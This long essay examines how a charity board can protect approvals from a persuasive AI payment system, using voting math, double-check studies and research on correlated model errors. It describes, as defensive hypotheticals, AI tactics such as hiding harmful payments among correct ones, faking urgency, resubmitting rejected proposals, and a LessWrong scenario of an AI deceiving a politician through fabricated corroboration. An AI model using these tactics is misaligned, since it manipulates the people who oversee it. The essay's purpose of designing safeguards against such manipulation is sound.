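A phishing campaign sends much the same email to everyone, so one report identifies all the copies. An AI system that talks to a group's members separately can give each of them a different argument, so one member's warning may not describe anything the others have seen. To warn each other effectively, members would have to share the conversations themselves.

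### Groups that defer to the machine

The groups described so far relied only on their own members. When an algorithm also gives advice, a group may follow it more readily than a person would alone. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. All of them saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used to score this risk. Ninety-three people decided alone. The rest formed 92 groups of two or three, and each group had to agree on an answer in a chat room.

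Groups gave the same answer as the algorithm in 73 percent of cases, and individuals in 60 percent. Groups rejected correct advice less often than individuals (24 percent of the time versus 37 percent), but they also followed wrong advice more often (68 percent versus 53 percent). The gain and the loss roughly canceled out because the algorithm was right about only 56.7 percent of the defendants. Groups were 57.8 percent accurate and individuals 55.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

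Judging from the chat logs, the extra deference seems to have arisen in two ways. Some groups opened by saying whether they agreed with the machine, so its answer became the starting point for their discussion. Others used it to settle disputes. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. If the charity's board did the same, the payment system's answer would decide its own promotion whenever members disagreed.

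The groups had some strengths. When they correctly overruled the algorithm, they were more confident than individuals were. Their accuracy was also nearly the same for Black and White defendants (a gap of 1.8 percentage points), while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White defendants.

COMPAS is very different from a persuasive chatbot. It gave a one-line prediction without reasons and couldn't answer objections. The participants were strangers who stood to earn 40 cents for each correct answer, and they had to reach consensus, which makes it tempting to use the prediction as a tiebreaker. A system that argues might win over a group even more easily, or its obvious interest in the outcome might put the members on guard, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

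Later work has mostly varied the setting without repeating this comparison. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, followed teams of mostly four to six workers who had an algorithm to help them. It could not compare teams with individuals, but observers thought that team members encouraged one another to keep using the tool, and that this added to its benefits. Such encouragement would work just as well to keep a team using a bad tool.

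Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Each participant made a prediction alone before seeing the algorithm's, and then the group discussed the case and decided by majority. Some groups also had a chatbot playing devil's advocate, which means arguing against a view to test it. A chatbot that argued against the algorithm and replied to members' points helped groups better judge when to follow the algorithm's advice. One that argued against the group's majority had no clear effect. The board could therefore ask one member to argue against the payment system's case, whatever the majority thinks. The other members probably won't appreciate it, since the groups with the most successful devil's advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

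Few experiments so far appear to have tested how a whole group responds to an AI system trying to persuade it, but the closest recent ones give reasons for caution. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot that expressed opinions on the topic. Those whose chatbot kept reinforcing their own views used more agreeable language with their human partner afterward. Two board members who have each consulted a flattering AI system before meeting might therefore have a pleasant discussion without testing each other's views.

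*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes how AI agents that joined with no special role affected groups of people settling on shared expressions. The effect on consensus did not grow steadily with the proportion of agents, and it was hard to predict from exchanges between one person and one agent. Where people's resistance to AI-generated expressions weakened, the groups converged strongly on wording that was more abstract and carried less information. Choosing expressions is different from approving payments, but the result suggests that combining results from experiments on single listeners cannot show how a board will respond to an AI system.

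### Second opinions and overconfident pairs

A member could instead consult one other person and then decide for herself. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied this in two experiments with 944 people. Participants could see an AI model's answer as they judged whether each movie review was positive or negative, and some also saw a second opinion on every review.

The second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to another person or to another AI model. This finding is more relevant to agreement among several AI advisers than to consulting a colleague.

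This trade-off may still be worthwhile for a board, because wrongly rejecting automatic payments would probably cost the charity far less than wrongly accepting them. Lu and colleagues likewise think routine second opinions are most useful when the stakes are high and the main worry is following bad advice.

A third experiment let people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one, aiming to reduce their acceptance of the AI's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones. Only a little over a third ever asked. Among those who did, the 31 people whose peers usually agreed with the AI accepted 47 percent of wrong answers, compared with 61 percent among similar people without that option. They did not reject significantly more of the right answers. This is promising, but 31 people is a very small sample, and the option did not achieve both aims when peers often disagreed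 with the AI.

The people who never asked had more education and more programming experience than those who did. A finance manager who is comfortable with software may be the least likely to think she needs a colleague's view. For decisions that could cause serious harm, the charity would do better to require consultation than to offer it.

One drawback of consulting a colleague is that agreement feels like proof. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* recounts, Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller (2012) asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities related to US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs. Everyone then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. They had good reason to, since each percentage point of error cost them a dollar of their bonus.

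The pairs were more confident than the individuals and gave less weight to outside advice. Their initial estimates were marginally more accurate, but this advantage disappeared after the revisions. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had given more weight to the outside estimates. The psychologists advised people to keep working together but to stay aware of the overconfidence it brings.

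Suppose the treasurer and the finance manager have both talked to the payment system and then agree over lunch that its argument is good. Agreeing makes them more confident, though they have little more information than either had before, and they may dismiss the auditor who could have corrected them. It would be safer to hear from the auditor before the two of them discuss it.

### A procedure for the board

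Nobody appears to have tested a complete consultation procedure against a persuasive AI system, so the following is a reasoned guess based on the experiments above.

Before opening the system's briefing or asking it anything, each board member writes down in a few lines how she would vote, how sure she is on a scale from 0 to 100, her main reason, and one relevant fact that the others may not know. She can then compare her later view with the note. Without it, someone whose confidence has moved from 30 to 43 may believe that she was always somewhere in the middle.

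Next, she consults someone who has neither spoken with the system nor read anything it wrote, such as a retired auditor or a finance officer she already knows at another charity. She hands over the question and the payment records themselves, but keeps back her own opinion and the system's summary until she has heard the answer, so that neither influences it. A fellow board member who has used the system doesn't qualify, however sensible he is, since the two of them might agree only because the system misled them both.

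Asking one such person is probably enough to begin with. Minson pointed out that, mathematically, going from one judge to two brings the largest gain, and each further person adds less. Hamlin and colleagues also found no significant advantage in reading the opinions of 5, 9 or 13 other people instead of one.

The board then compares the notes with what each member thinks now and with what the outsiders said. Anyone who has changed her mind names the fact or argument that persuaded her, and another member checks it at the source, such as a bank statement or the other charity's accounts. Members should also read one another's conversations with the system. If it talked to the treasurer only about savings and to the secretary only about staff workload, each may have missed a drawback that the other heard about. Waiting is justified if nobody can trace a change of mind to a checkable reason,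 although this doesn't prove manipulation.

This routine is unlikely to improve the board's judgment dramatically. Hamlin and colleagues tested a similar one with 250 people who judged whether written accounts of holidays were true. Most of them gave a judgment and their reasons, read other people's, and then revised their own. Accuracy across the whole experiment rose from 64.6 to 66.6 percent, and some of that gain may have come just from taking a second look. Holiday stories offer little to check, though, whereas a payment proposal comes with invoices, contracts and a record of past errors.

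The procedure might take each member an hour or two, so the charity should keep it for decisions that could do serious harm before anyone could reverse them. If the members are still divided after comparing notes, they should not ask the system to break the tie. Meanwhile, a person keeps approving the payments, and the members can find out which missing fact would settle their disagreement.

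## Choosing how many people must approve

After the members have compared notes, they vote. The charity's motion needs three votes out of five, a threshold the board probably inherited and never thought about. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how well this threshold protects the charity from an AI system that argues for the motion, and of the drawbacks of a stricter rule.

### Five members who give way independently

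Suppose automatic payments would harm the charity, and the system persuades each member to vote for them with probability *p*, independently of the others. If one person decides, the harmful proposal passes with probability *p*. If two named people must both sign, it passes with probability *p*².

To win a majority of five, the system needs at least three members. The chance that it wins one particular trio and fails with the other two members is *p*³(1 − *p*)², and a board of five contains ten possible trios. There are also five ways to win exactly four members and one way to win all five, so the proposal passes with probability

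10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When *p* is 0.3, the three terms are 13.23, 2.84 and 0.24 percent, which add up to about 16.3 percent. The last column of the table below shows the results of the same formulas for a good proposal that each member backs with probability 0.9.

| Approval rule | Harmful proposal passes, *p* = 0.3 | Harmful proposal passes, *p* = 0.6 | Good proposal passes |
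|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Two named people, both | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Three of five | 16.3% | 68.3% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 33.7% | 91.9% |
| Five of five | 0.24% | 7.8% | 59.0% |

Requiring two signatures stops more harmful proposals than requiring a majority of five, because the system must persuade both signatories but can get a majority by persuading any of ten groups of three. This advantage shrinks if the signatories aren't named in advance. Suppose each of the charity's twelve administrators has a 5 percent chance of giving way. If any two of them can raise the payment limit together, the chance that at least two give way is about 12 percent. If two named administrators must both approve, the chance that both give way is 0.25 percent.

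All these figures assume that each member gives way independently of the others. If the five members have read the same misleading briefing, they will tend to give way together, and the figure for every rule in the table will move back toward the figure for one person.

### Condorcet's theorem in reverse

At *p* = 0.6 the charity would be safer letting one member decide than taking a vote. This follows from a theorem that people usually cite in favor of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he assumed the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Under those assumptions, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

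But if each voter is wrong more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A persuader that wins over more than half of the people it talks to therefore benefits from a bigger board. Expanding the board from five members to nine lowers the chance of a harmful majority from 16.3 to 9.9 percent when *p* is 0.3, but raises it from 68.3 to 73.3 percent when *p* is 0.6.

The formula fits some real votes well. Based on the accuracy of individual votes in Burdea and Woon's experiment, it predicts that groups that had not talked would get about 92 percent of easy claims and 21 percent of hard ones right, and they actually got 92 and 22 percent right. For easy claims after a chat, it predicts 95 percent, but those groups got only 83 percent right. In a separate review, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental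 tension. Members learn partly from the same papers and from one another, which can make them err together.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for a real board. In the survey, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. If that figure applied to the charity, which is doubtful, the harmful proposal would pass 46 percent of the time under a majority vote, which is hardly better than with one decider. Requiring four of five members to approve would lower that to 16 percent.

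Individual defenses are still worth having under a good approval rule. Suppose a warning halves each member's chance of giving in to manipulation, from 30 to 15 percent. If one person decides, the risk that the manipulation succeeds also halves. If a majority of five must approve, that risk falls from 16.3 to 2.7 percent, or to about a sixth.

### What caution costs

Requiring unanimity also blocks many good proposals. If each of the five board members independently backs a good proposal with probability 0.9, a majority passes it 99.1 percent of the time, but all five agree only 59 percent of the time. The charity would reject about two good proposals in five, mostly because one member had misunderstood something or was in a bad mood.

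The economists Sah and Stiglitz analyzed this trade-off in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985). They compared a hierarchy, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with what they called a polyarchy, in which either reviewer can accept it. If each reviewer independently likes a project with probability *p*, it passes the hierarchy with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. The charity's twelve administrators have unintentionally formed a polyarchy.

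Which error matters more depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do. Suppose nine proposals in ten are good, and *p* is 0.3 for the harmful ones. Moving from three votes to four blocks another 13.2 percent of the harmful proposals and 7.3 percent of the good ones. Since there are nine times as many good proposals, the change is worthwhile if the harm from a bad one is more than about five times the benefit of a good one (9 × 7.3 ÷ 13.2). Moving from four votes to five is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about a hundred times the benefit. Against a better persuader, with *p* at 0.6, those thresholds fall to about two and eleven times.

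Automatic payments could plausibly lose five times their expected gain, since they save some staff time but could empty the account. Requiring four votes therefore seems sensible. Four of five also does better than two signatures in every column of the table, though it takes more people's time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz list this time, and the delay in reaching agreement, among the drawbacks of committees.

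Rejecting a good proposal often does less harm than the table suggests, because its supporters can improve it and try again. But an AI system can also resubmit a harmful proposal repeatedly. If it brought the harmful proposal back ten times and the members' responses were independent each time, the proposal would have about a 27 percent chance of passing at least once under the four-vote rule. The board could refuse to reconsider a rejected proposal for, say, six months unless someone presents a new fact.

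Another drawback of strict rules is that unanimity lets one member block any motion, including one to take powers away from the AI system. If the system persuades each member with probability 0.3, it has an 83 percent chance of persuading at least one to vote to keep its powers. A high threshold protects the charity only when acting is more dangerous than doing nothing, so granting a power should take more votes than withdrawing it.

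### Whether the second approver looks

The 9 percent figure for two signatures assumes that the second signatory examines the proposal as carefully as if she were deciding alone. If she does so only a fraction *c* of the time and otherwise signs whatever the first person has signed, the proposal passes with probability *p*(*cp* + 1 − *c*). At *p* = 0.3, the risk rises to 19.5 percent if she examines proposals half the time and to 27.9 percent if she does so a tenth of the time, even though the form still carries two signatures.

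After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might make the plants less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. The second is social shirking, in which each guard does less because he counts on the others. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. For example, a board might overcompensate by raising the payment system's limit because two people now sign.

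Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a simulation of a generic security system. Common-mode error could make additional guards counterproductive, but overcompensation by itself did not. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. A simulation can show that these mechanisms work as described, but not how strong they are at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some could still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right for approvers as well. Sagan's argument is a reason to find out what a second signature adds, not to go back to requiring only one.

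Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. For 3,296 of those doses (92.5 percent), the first nurse shared information that could influence the second before the second nurse checked, which the researchers call a primed check. Nurses skipped or did not finish 231 checks and did only 36 (1 percent) independently.

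Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Where the check was optional, nurses chose to make one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a check. Perhaps nurses take a check more seriously when they choose to ask for it than when they need a signature, or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides little evidence on whether independent checking works. It does show that a rule requiring two people rarely results in an independent check.

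Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks work better than one. Most comparisons in that review had not established whether the checks were independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, hospital staff spotted or avoided a median of six of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

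People may sign off automatically without being lazy, because checking takes time and rarely finds a problem. Each double-check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, a charity with 500 payments a month would spend about 53 hours a month on second checks, and nearly all of the invoices would be fine. Someone who has approved 400 correct invoices has learned that looking makes no difference, so an AI system can get a harmful payment approved just by placing it among correct ones.

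### Two people who go wrong together

A second approver can look carefully and still join in the wrongdoing. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the two-person rule, or four-eyes principle, against bribery. In a game with 192 participants, a briber could send money to an official, who could turn it down, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favor. Each favor harmed the public more than it benefited the briber and the official combined.

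Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Members of a pair first answered separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answer and chose again, then could chat for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest answer stood, so either member could veto the favor.

Lone officials did the favor in 25 percent of cases. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed in about 6 percent of cases. Pairs did the favor in 47 percent of cases when each member received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. When the two disagreed at first, 73 percent of the deals still went through with full bribes and 53 percent with split bribes, even though the reluctant official could have blocked the deal by continuing to refuse. Only about 12 percent of the statements in the chats mentioned the harm to others.

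The damage seems to have happened while the officials were reconsidering. If their first answers had been final and either official could veto a deal, about 24 and 22 percent of the deals would have gone through, roughly the same as with one official. But there were only 28 pairs, and people might answer differently if they knew they could not change their minds.

Requiring more approvals can also make each person more willing to approve. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had online groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Among people whose own vote would decide the outcome, 49 percent voted to take the money when one vote was enough, 63 percent when two were needed, and 78 percent when all three were needed. This was partly because people felt less responsible when others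 could have stopped the theft, and partly because they liked to agree with their group.

So a person's *p* can change with the voting rule, and the table overstates how well strict rules work if members rely on one another in this way. But the stricter rule still helped. In a version where everyone voted at the same time, 67 percent voted to take the money when one vote was enough, 73 percent when two were necessary and 79 percent under unanimity. At those rates, about 82 percent of groups would take it by majority and 49 percent by unanimity. If people had voted yes under unanimity only as often as they did when one vote was enough, 30 percent of groups would have taken it.

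Other experiments suggest that pairs do not always behave worse than individuals. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024), finance professionals and students could take money from 16 other people, either alone or in pairs that had to agree. Pairs took about as much as individuals. In a bribery game, requiring a second person on the briber's side made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Behnk, Hao and Reuben found that groups behave worse only if the partner takes an active part in the decision.

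All these participants knew what they were doing and were paid for it. A deceived treasurer thinks he is helping the charity and has no guilt to share, so the experiments on guilt are less relevant to him than the hospital studies. Schickora's pairs are still relevant because once one approver is in favor, the other faces a colleague who wants a yes and has arguments ready. A veto gives little protection if its holder gives it up after a minute's chat.

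### Making the second check separate

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes how to carry out an independent check. After the first nurse prepares a dose, the second compares it with the original order, without looking at the first nurse's check until the comparison is finished.

The charity could copy this almost exactly. The finance manager approves a payment, and the software hides her decision and the AI system's recommendation from the treasurer. He opens the supplier's invoice and the contract, types in the amount and account number from them, and records yes or no. The software compares the two entries only after he has done this. He cannot sign without looking, because the screen shows him nothing to copy. The invoices have to be stored where the AI system cannot edit them, or he may be checking its work against documents it could have changed.

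The second approver should also have nothing to gain from a yes. If automatic payments would free the treasurer's Fridays, someone else should be the second approver when the charity decides whether to adopt them. The second approver also needs an easy way to object. In one version of a bribery experiment in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), a separate monitor can pay to report an attempted bribe, with only a 50 percent chance that the briber is fined. The researchers note that the cost and uncertainty make reporting less appealing, much as they do in real life. At the charity, the second approver should be able to raise a concern without losing anything by it, and somebody should always follow it up.

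Discussion helped groups correct mistakes on hard questions, but in the bribery game it led honest officials to give up their vetoes. One answer is to let members change a yes to a no as soon as they hear a colleague's doubts, while requiring a written reason and a wait until the next day to change a no to a yes. Nobody has tested this rule on a board, but it would keep most of the benefit of discussion and remove the quickest way to talk a member out of a veto.

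Finally, the charity should check fewer things. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking during preparation detected errors better in units that limited it to high-alert drugs than in those that checked everything. The units may have differed in other ways, but the result fits a medication-safety institute's warning, quoted in the survey, that constant checking turns into a ritual. The treasurer might examine every payment above £5,000, every new payee and every changed account number, plus a few small payments at random. An auditor could occasionally slip in a false invoice to test whether he is looking. If he stops 12 out of 20, the charity can estimate that he catches roughly 60% of false invoices.

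### Vetoes, majorities and delays

A veto suits actions that could do serious harm before anyone can reverse them, provided that delay does little damage. A majority vote suits decisions that the board can revisit, where the members are more likely to be right than wrong and a lost opportunity would be about as bad as a mistake. Choosing next year's auditor is probably one such decision.

How the board words a veto matters as much as who holds it. If the rule is "it happens unless someone objects", a member who is busy or embarrassed lets the proposal through, which can't happen if the rule is "nothing happens until both have approved". Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied situations in which one person's costly act is enough to bring about a good outcome. When most people are moral, one person alone is more likely to act than a group is, because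 members of a group can leave it to one another. A board of decent people therefore should not rely on somebody speaking up, and should count silence as a no.

A delay can help when a second signature would be impractical. Suppose one administrator can raise the payment limit, but the change takes effect only after 24 hours, and the software notifies four colleagues, any of whom can stop it. If each colleague independently notices and objects with probability 0.3, the chance that nobody does is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. A harmful change that the administrator accepts with probability 0.3 then gets through 7 percent of the time, slightly less often than with two signatures. If the colleagues mostly ignore such notices and object with probability 0.1, it gets through 20 percent of the time. Making one named colleague responsible for reading the notices each day would help.

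Waiting also gives persuasion time to fade, but nobody measured how much of AI's effect on survey participants remained after a week. The payment system could also keep repeating its case during that week. A delay therefore works better if members use the time to check facts and the system is not allowed to contact them about the proposal.

For the charity's list, the rules might look like this:

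| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Give the system power to approve payments | Four of five, after a two-week wait |
| Start a trial or extend one | Four of five, since a trial grants the same power |
| Raise the limit in the software | Two named administrators working from the board's minutes, plus a 24-hour wait |
| Release a large payment | Two named signatories, the second working from the invoice |
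| Suspend automatic approval | Any one board member, at once |
| Restart it after a suspension | Four of five |
| Withdraw the power for good | Three of five |

### Who may override in an emergency

Every rule in this table will eventually delay something urgent, such as a deposit for a builder to fix a leaking roof while a signatory is in the hospital. Most organizations therefore let a senior person act alone in an emergency, but that exception can undo the protection.

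Suppose two named people must approve a large payment, but the director may release it alone if it is urgent. Each of the three gives way with probability 0.3, and the AI system can always make its case look urgent. The payment is blocked only if the director refuses (0.7) and at least one signatory also refuses (0.91), so it goes out with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.91, or 36 percent. This is worse than the 30 percent chance with a single decider, because the system has two ways to succeed. If the director is also one of the two signatories, the chance is 30 percent, and requiring the other signatory's approval adds no protection.

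Urgency is also easy for a manipulator to create. A caller who gives a bank customer ten minutes to read out her security code is pressing her to drop her usual caution because of a supposed emergency. A payment system that prepares invoices could hold one back until the day it is due, then truthfully report that there is no time for a second check.

The safest emergency power is the power to stop, which every board member already has. For payments that can't wait, a deputy can stand in for a missing signatory, so that two people still approve. The deputy's approval should count only while the signatory is absent. If either of them could sign at any time, the AI system would need to persuade only one person from each pair, and its chance of success would rise from 9 to 26 percent.

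If the charity still wants someone to be able to act alone, it can limit what that person can do. The override might allow a single payment of up to £2,000 to a supplier the charity has paid before, and notify the whole board immediately. It should never allow the person to change a limit, add a payee or extend the system's powers, since those changes would remain in force after the emergency. The person who holds the override should not work with the AI system every day. They should confirm the emergency by telephoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

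The board should also count how often anyone uses the override. One use a year is probably for an emergency, but if people use it every month, it has become the normal way to pay bills and the charity needs another signatory.

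## Keeping members from relying on the same AI source

Requiring four votes out of five protects the charity well only if the five members judge for themselves. The board therefore needs to know how many separate sources its members draw on.

### A floor that extra votes cannot lower

Suppose that with probability *c* a common source decides for everyone. It persuades all the members to back a harmful proposal with probability *p*, and otherwise persuades none of them. The rest of the time, members give way independently, each with probability *p*. If *R* is the chance that the proposal passes when members are independent, its overall chance of passing is

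*cp* + (1 − *c*)*R*

For a unanimous vote of five, *R* is *p*⁵. When *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5, the two terms are 15 and 0.12 percent, so the harmful proposal passes 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.24 percent when *c* is 0. Under majority rule, the corresponding figures are 23.2 and 16.3 percent.

| Approval rule (*p* = 0.3) | No common source | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
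| One person | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two named people, both | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| Three of five | 16.3% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| Five of five | 0.24% | 3.2% | 15.1% |

Adding members and requiring them all to agree can reduce *R* nearly to zero, but *cp* stays the same, because a source that persuades everyone satisfies any voting rule. A board of fifty that required unanimity would still pass the harmful proposal 15 percent of the time. The board can get below 15 percent only by making the source less persuasive or relying on it less. With *c* at 0.5, requiring five votes instead of four lowers the risk only from 16.5 to 15.1 percent. Keeping the four-vote rule and cutting *c* to 0.1 lowers it to 5.8 percent.

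The model is crude, since a real briefing might persuade three members and leave two unmoved. Nobody knows *c* for a real board, though it presumably rises when a divided group lets an algorithm break the tie. Sharing a source can sometimes lower the risk slightly. If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, the risk under majority rule falls from 68.3 to 64.1 percent, because most independent members would probably have been persuaded anyway.

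A common source also makes agreement less informative. If members back good proposals with probability 0.9 and harmful ones with probability 0.3, as before, five independent yes votes are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely for a good proposal as for a harmful one. If a common source with the same probabilities determines all five votes half the time, the ratio falls to about five. People tend to overlook this dependence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models a worker who overlooks how much of an AI's evidence she already has. She counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate.

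Independent judges should disagree fairly often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61 percent of the time. At the same accuracy, five independent board members would unanimously approve ten good proposals in a row only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A board with ten unanimous votes in a row should check whether its members relied on the same AI source, although easy questions could also explain the record.

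### Rival companies, shared mistakes

Five board members who each choose their own AI assistant may think they have five sources when they are relying on one. An AI assistant can be what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Members can see colleagues influence each other in a meeting, but they may never notice that they share an AI source.

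Using different assistants only partly solves the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

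*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide roughly as much statistical information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Here *ρ* was 0.56, so three judges from three companies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

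The closest equivalent of the board's floor is how often every model fails at once, which an average correlation doesn't measure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted, so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8 percent. Those shared failures amount to only 17 problems, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

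Rival companies' models may make the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text and then refined in similar ways, though Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

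Agreement between models can still be good evidence when answers are checkable. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science problems and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading errors, and in another all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Agreement may be weaker evidence on questions of judgment. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why pupils were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions, and the models agreed with one another much more than with the diagnoses that people had settled on. Whether to trust a payment system is more like these questions of judgment than like the science problems.

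Models may share ideas as well as errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same request. Even so, when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that 18 models tended to express the same ideas in different words. Five board members who each consulted a model could therefore bring the same argument to a meeting in different words and mistake their agreement for independent support.

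### An adviser that also reaches one's allies

The models in those studies weren't trying to persuade anyone. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines one that is. A politician's AI tries to make him distrust a longtime adviser by telling him that the adviser is undermining him. Several other sources then seem to confirm the accusation, but they all trace back in some way to the same AI: his chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a report criticizing the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand what the adviser opposed. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest it can find.

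The post mainly argues that such an AI wouldn't need to be unusually eloquent, because it would have earned trust by being right about other things, and anyone who stopped to check its advice would fall behind those who didn't. It could also mislead people using only true facts, as the flattering chatbot did in the simulation.

A critic in the comments compares such AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. The critic notes that politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, yet democracies have survived, and expects much the same from AI unless decision makers can no longer follow the issues even with help from opposing advisers. The post's author replies that a human adviser could rarely influence so many other decision makers and did not summarize everything they read. The critic then agrees that people would be strongly tempted to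 defer to AIs as capable as the author imagines, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it.

The scenario assumes AIs that outperform people at every remote job, want to deceive them and may cooperate with one another, and it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. But the argument about reach applies to the board without those assumptions, because the payment system already drafts the papers and answers all five members' questions. AI errors can also spread through an organization without any intent to deceive. Another commenter points to a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a soccer match. An AI had invented one piece of the evidence the force cited, an earlier visit by the fans' team.

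### Several AIs advising one person

A member might try to protect herself by asking several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 people who each made 50 predictions about other people's income, reoffending or interest in a second date. For each prediction, participants recorded an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time, and answered again.

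Three AIs were better than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. Five AIs did not significantly improve on one in any task, perhaps because three-to-two splits confused people.

How far the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. When all three AIs contradicted participants who had started with the right answer, those participants kept it 21 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the task. When one of the three agreed with them, they kept it 60 to 75 percent of the time. Following a unanimous panel usually helped, because such panels were mostly right. But an AI system that supplied the whole panel could make it unanimous at any time. Another 88 people saw three AIs with names, faces and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to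 people's accuracy or to how often they followed the advice.

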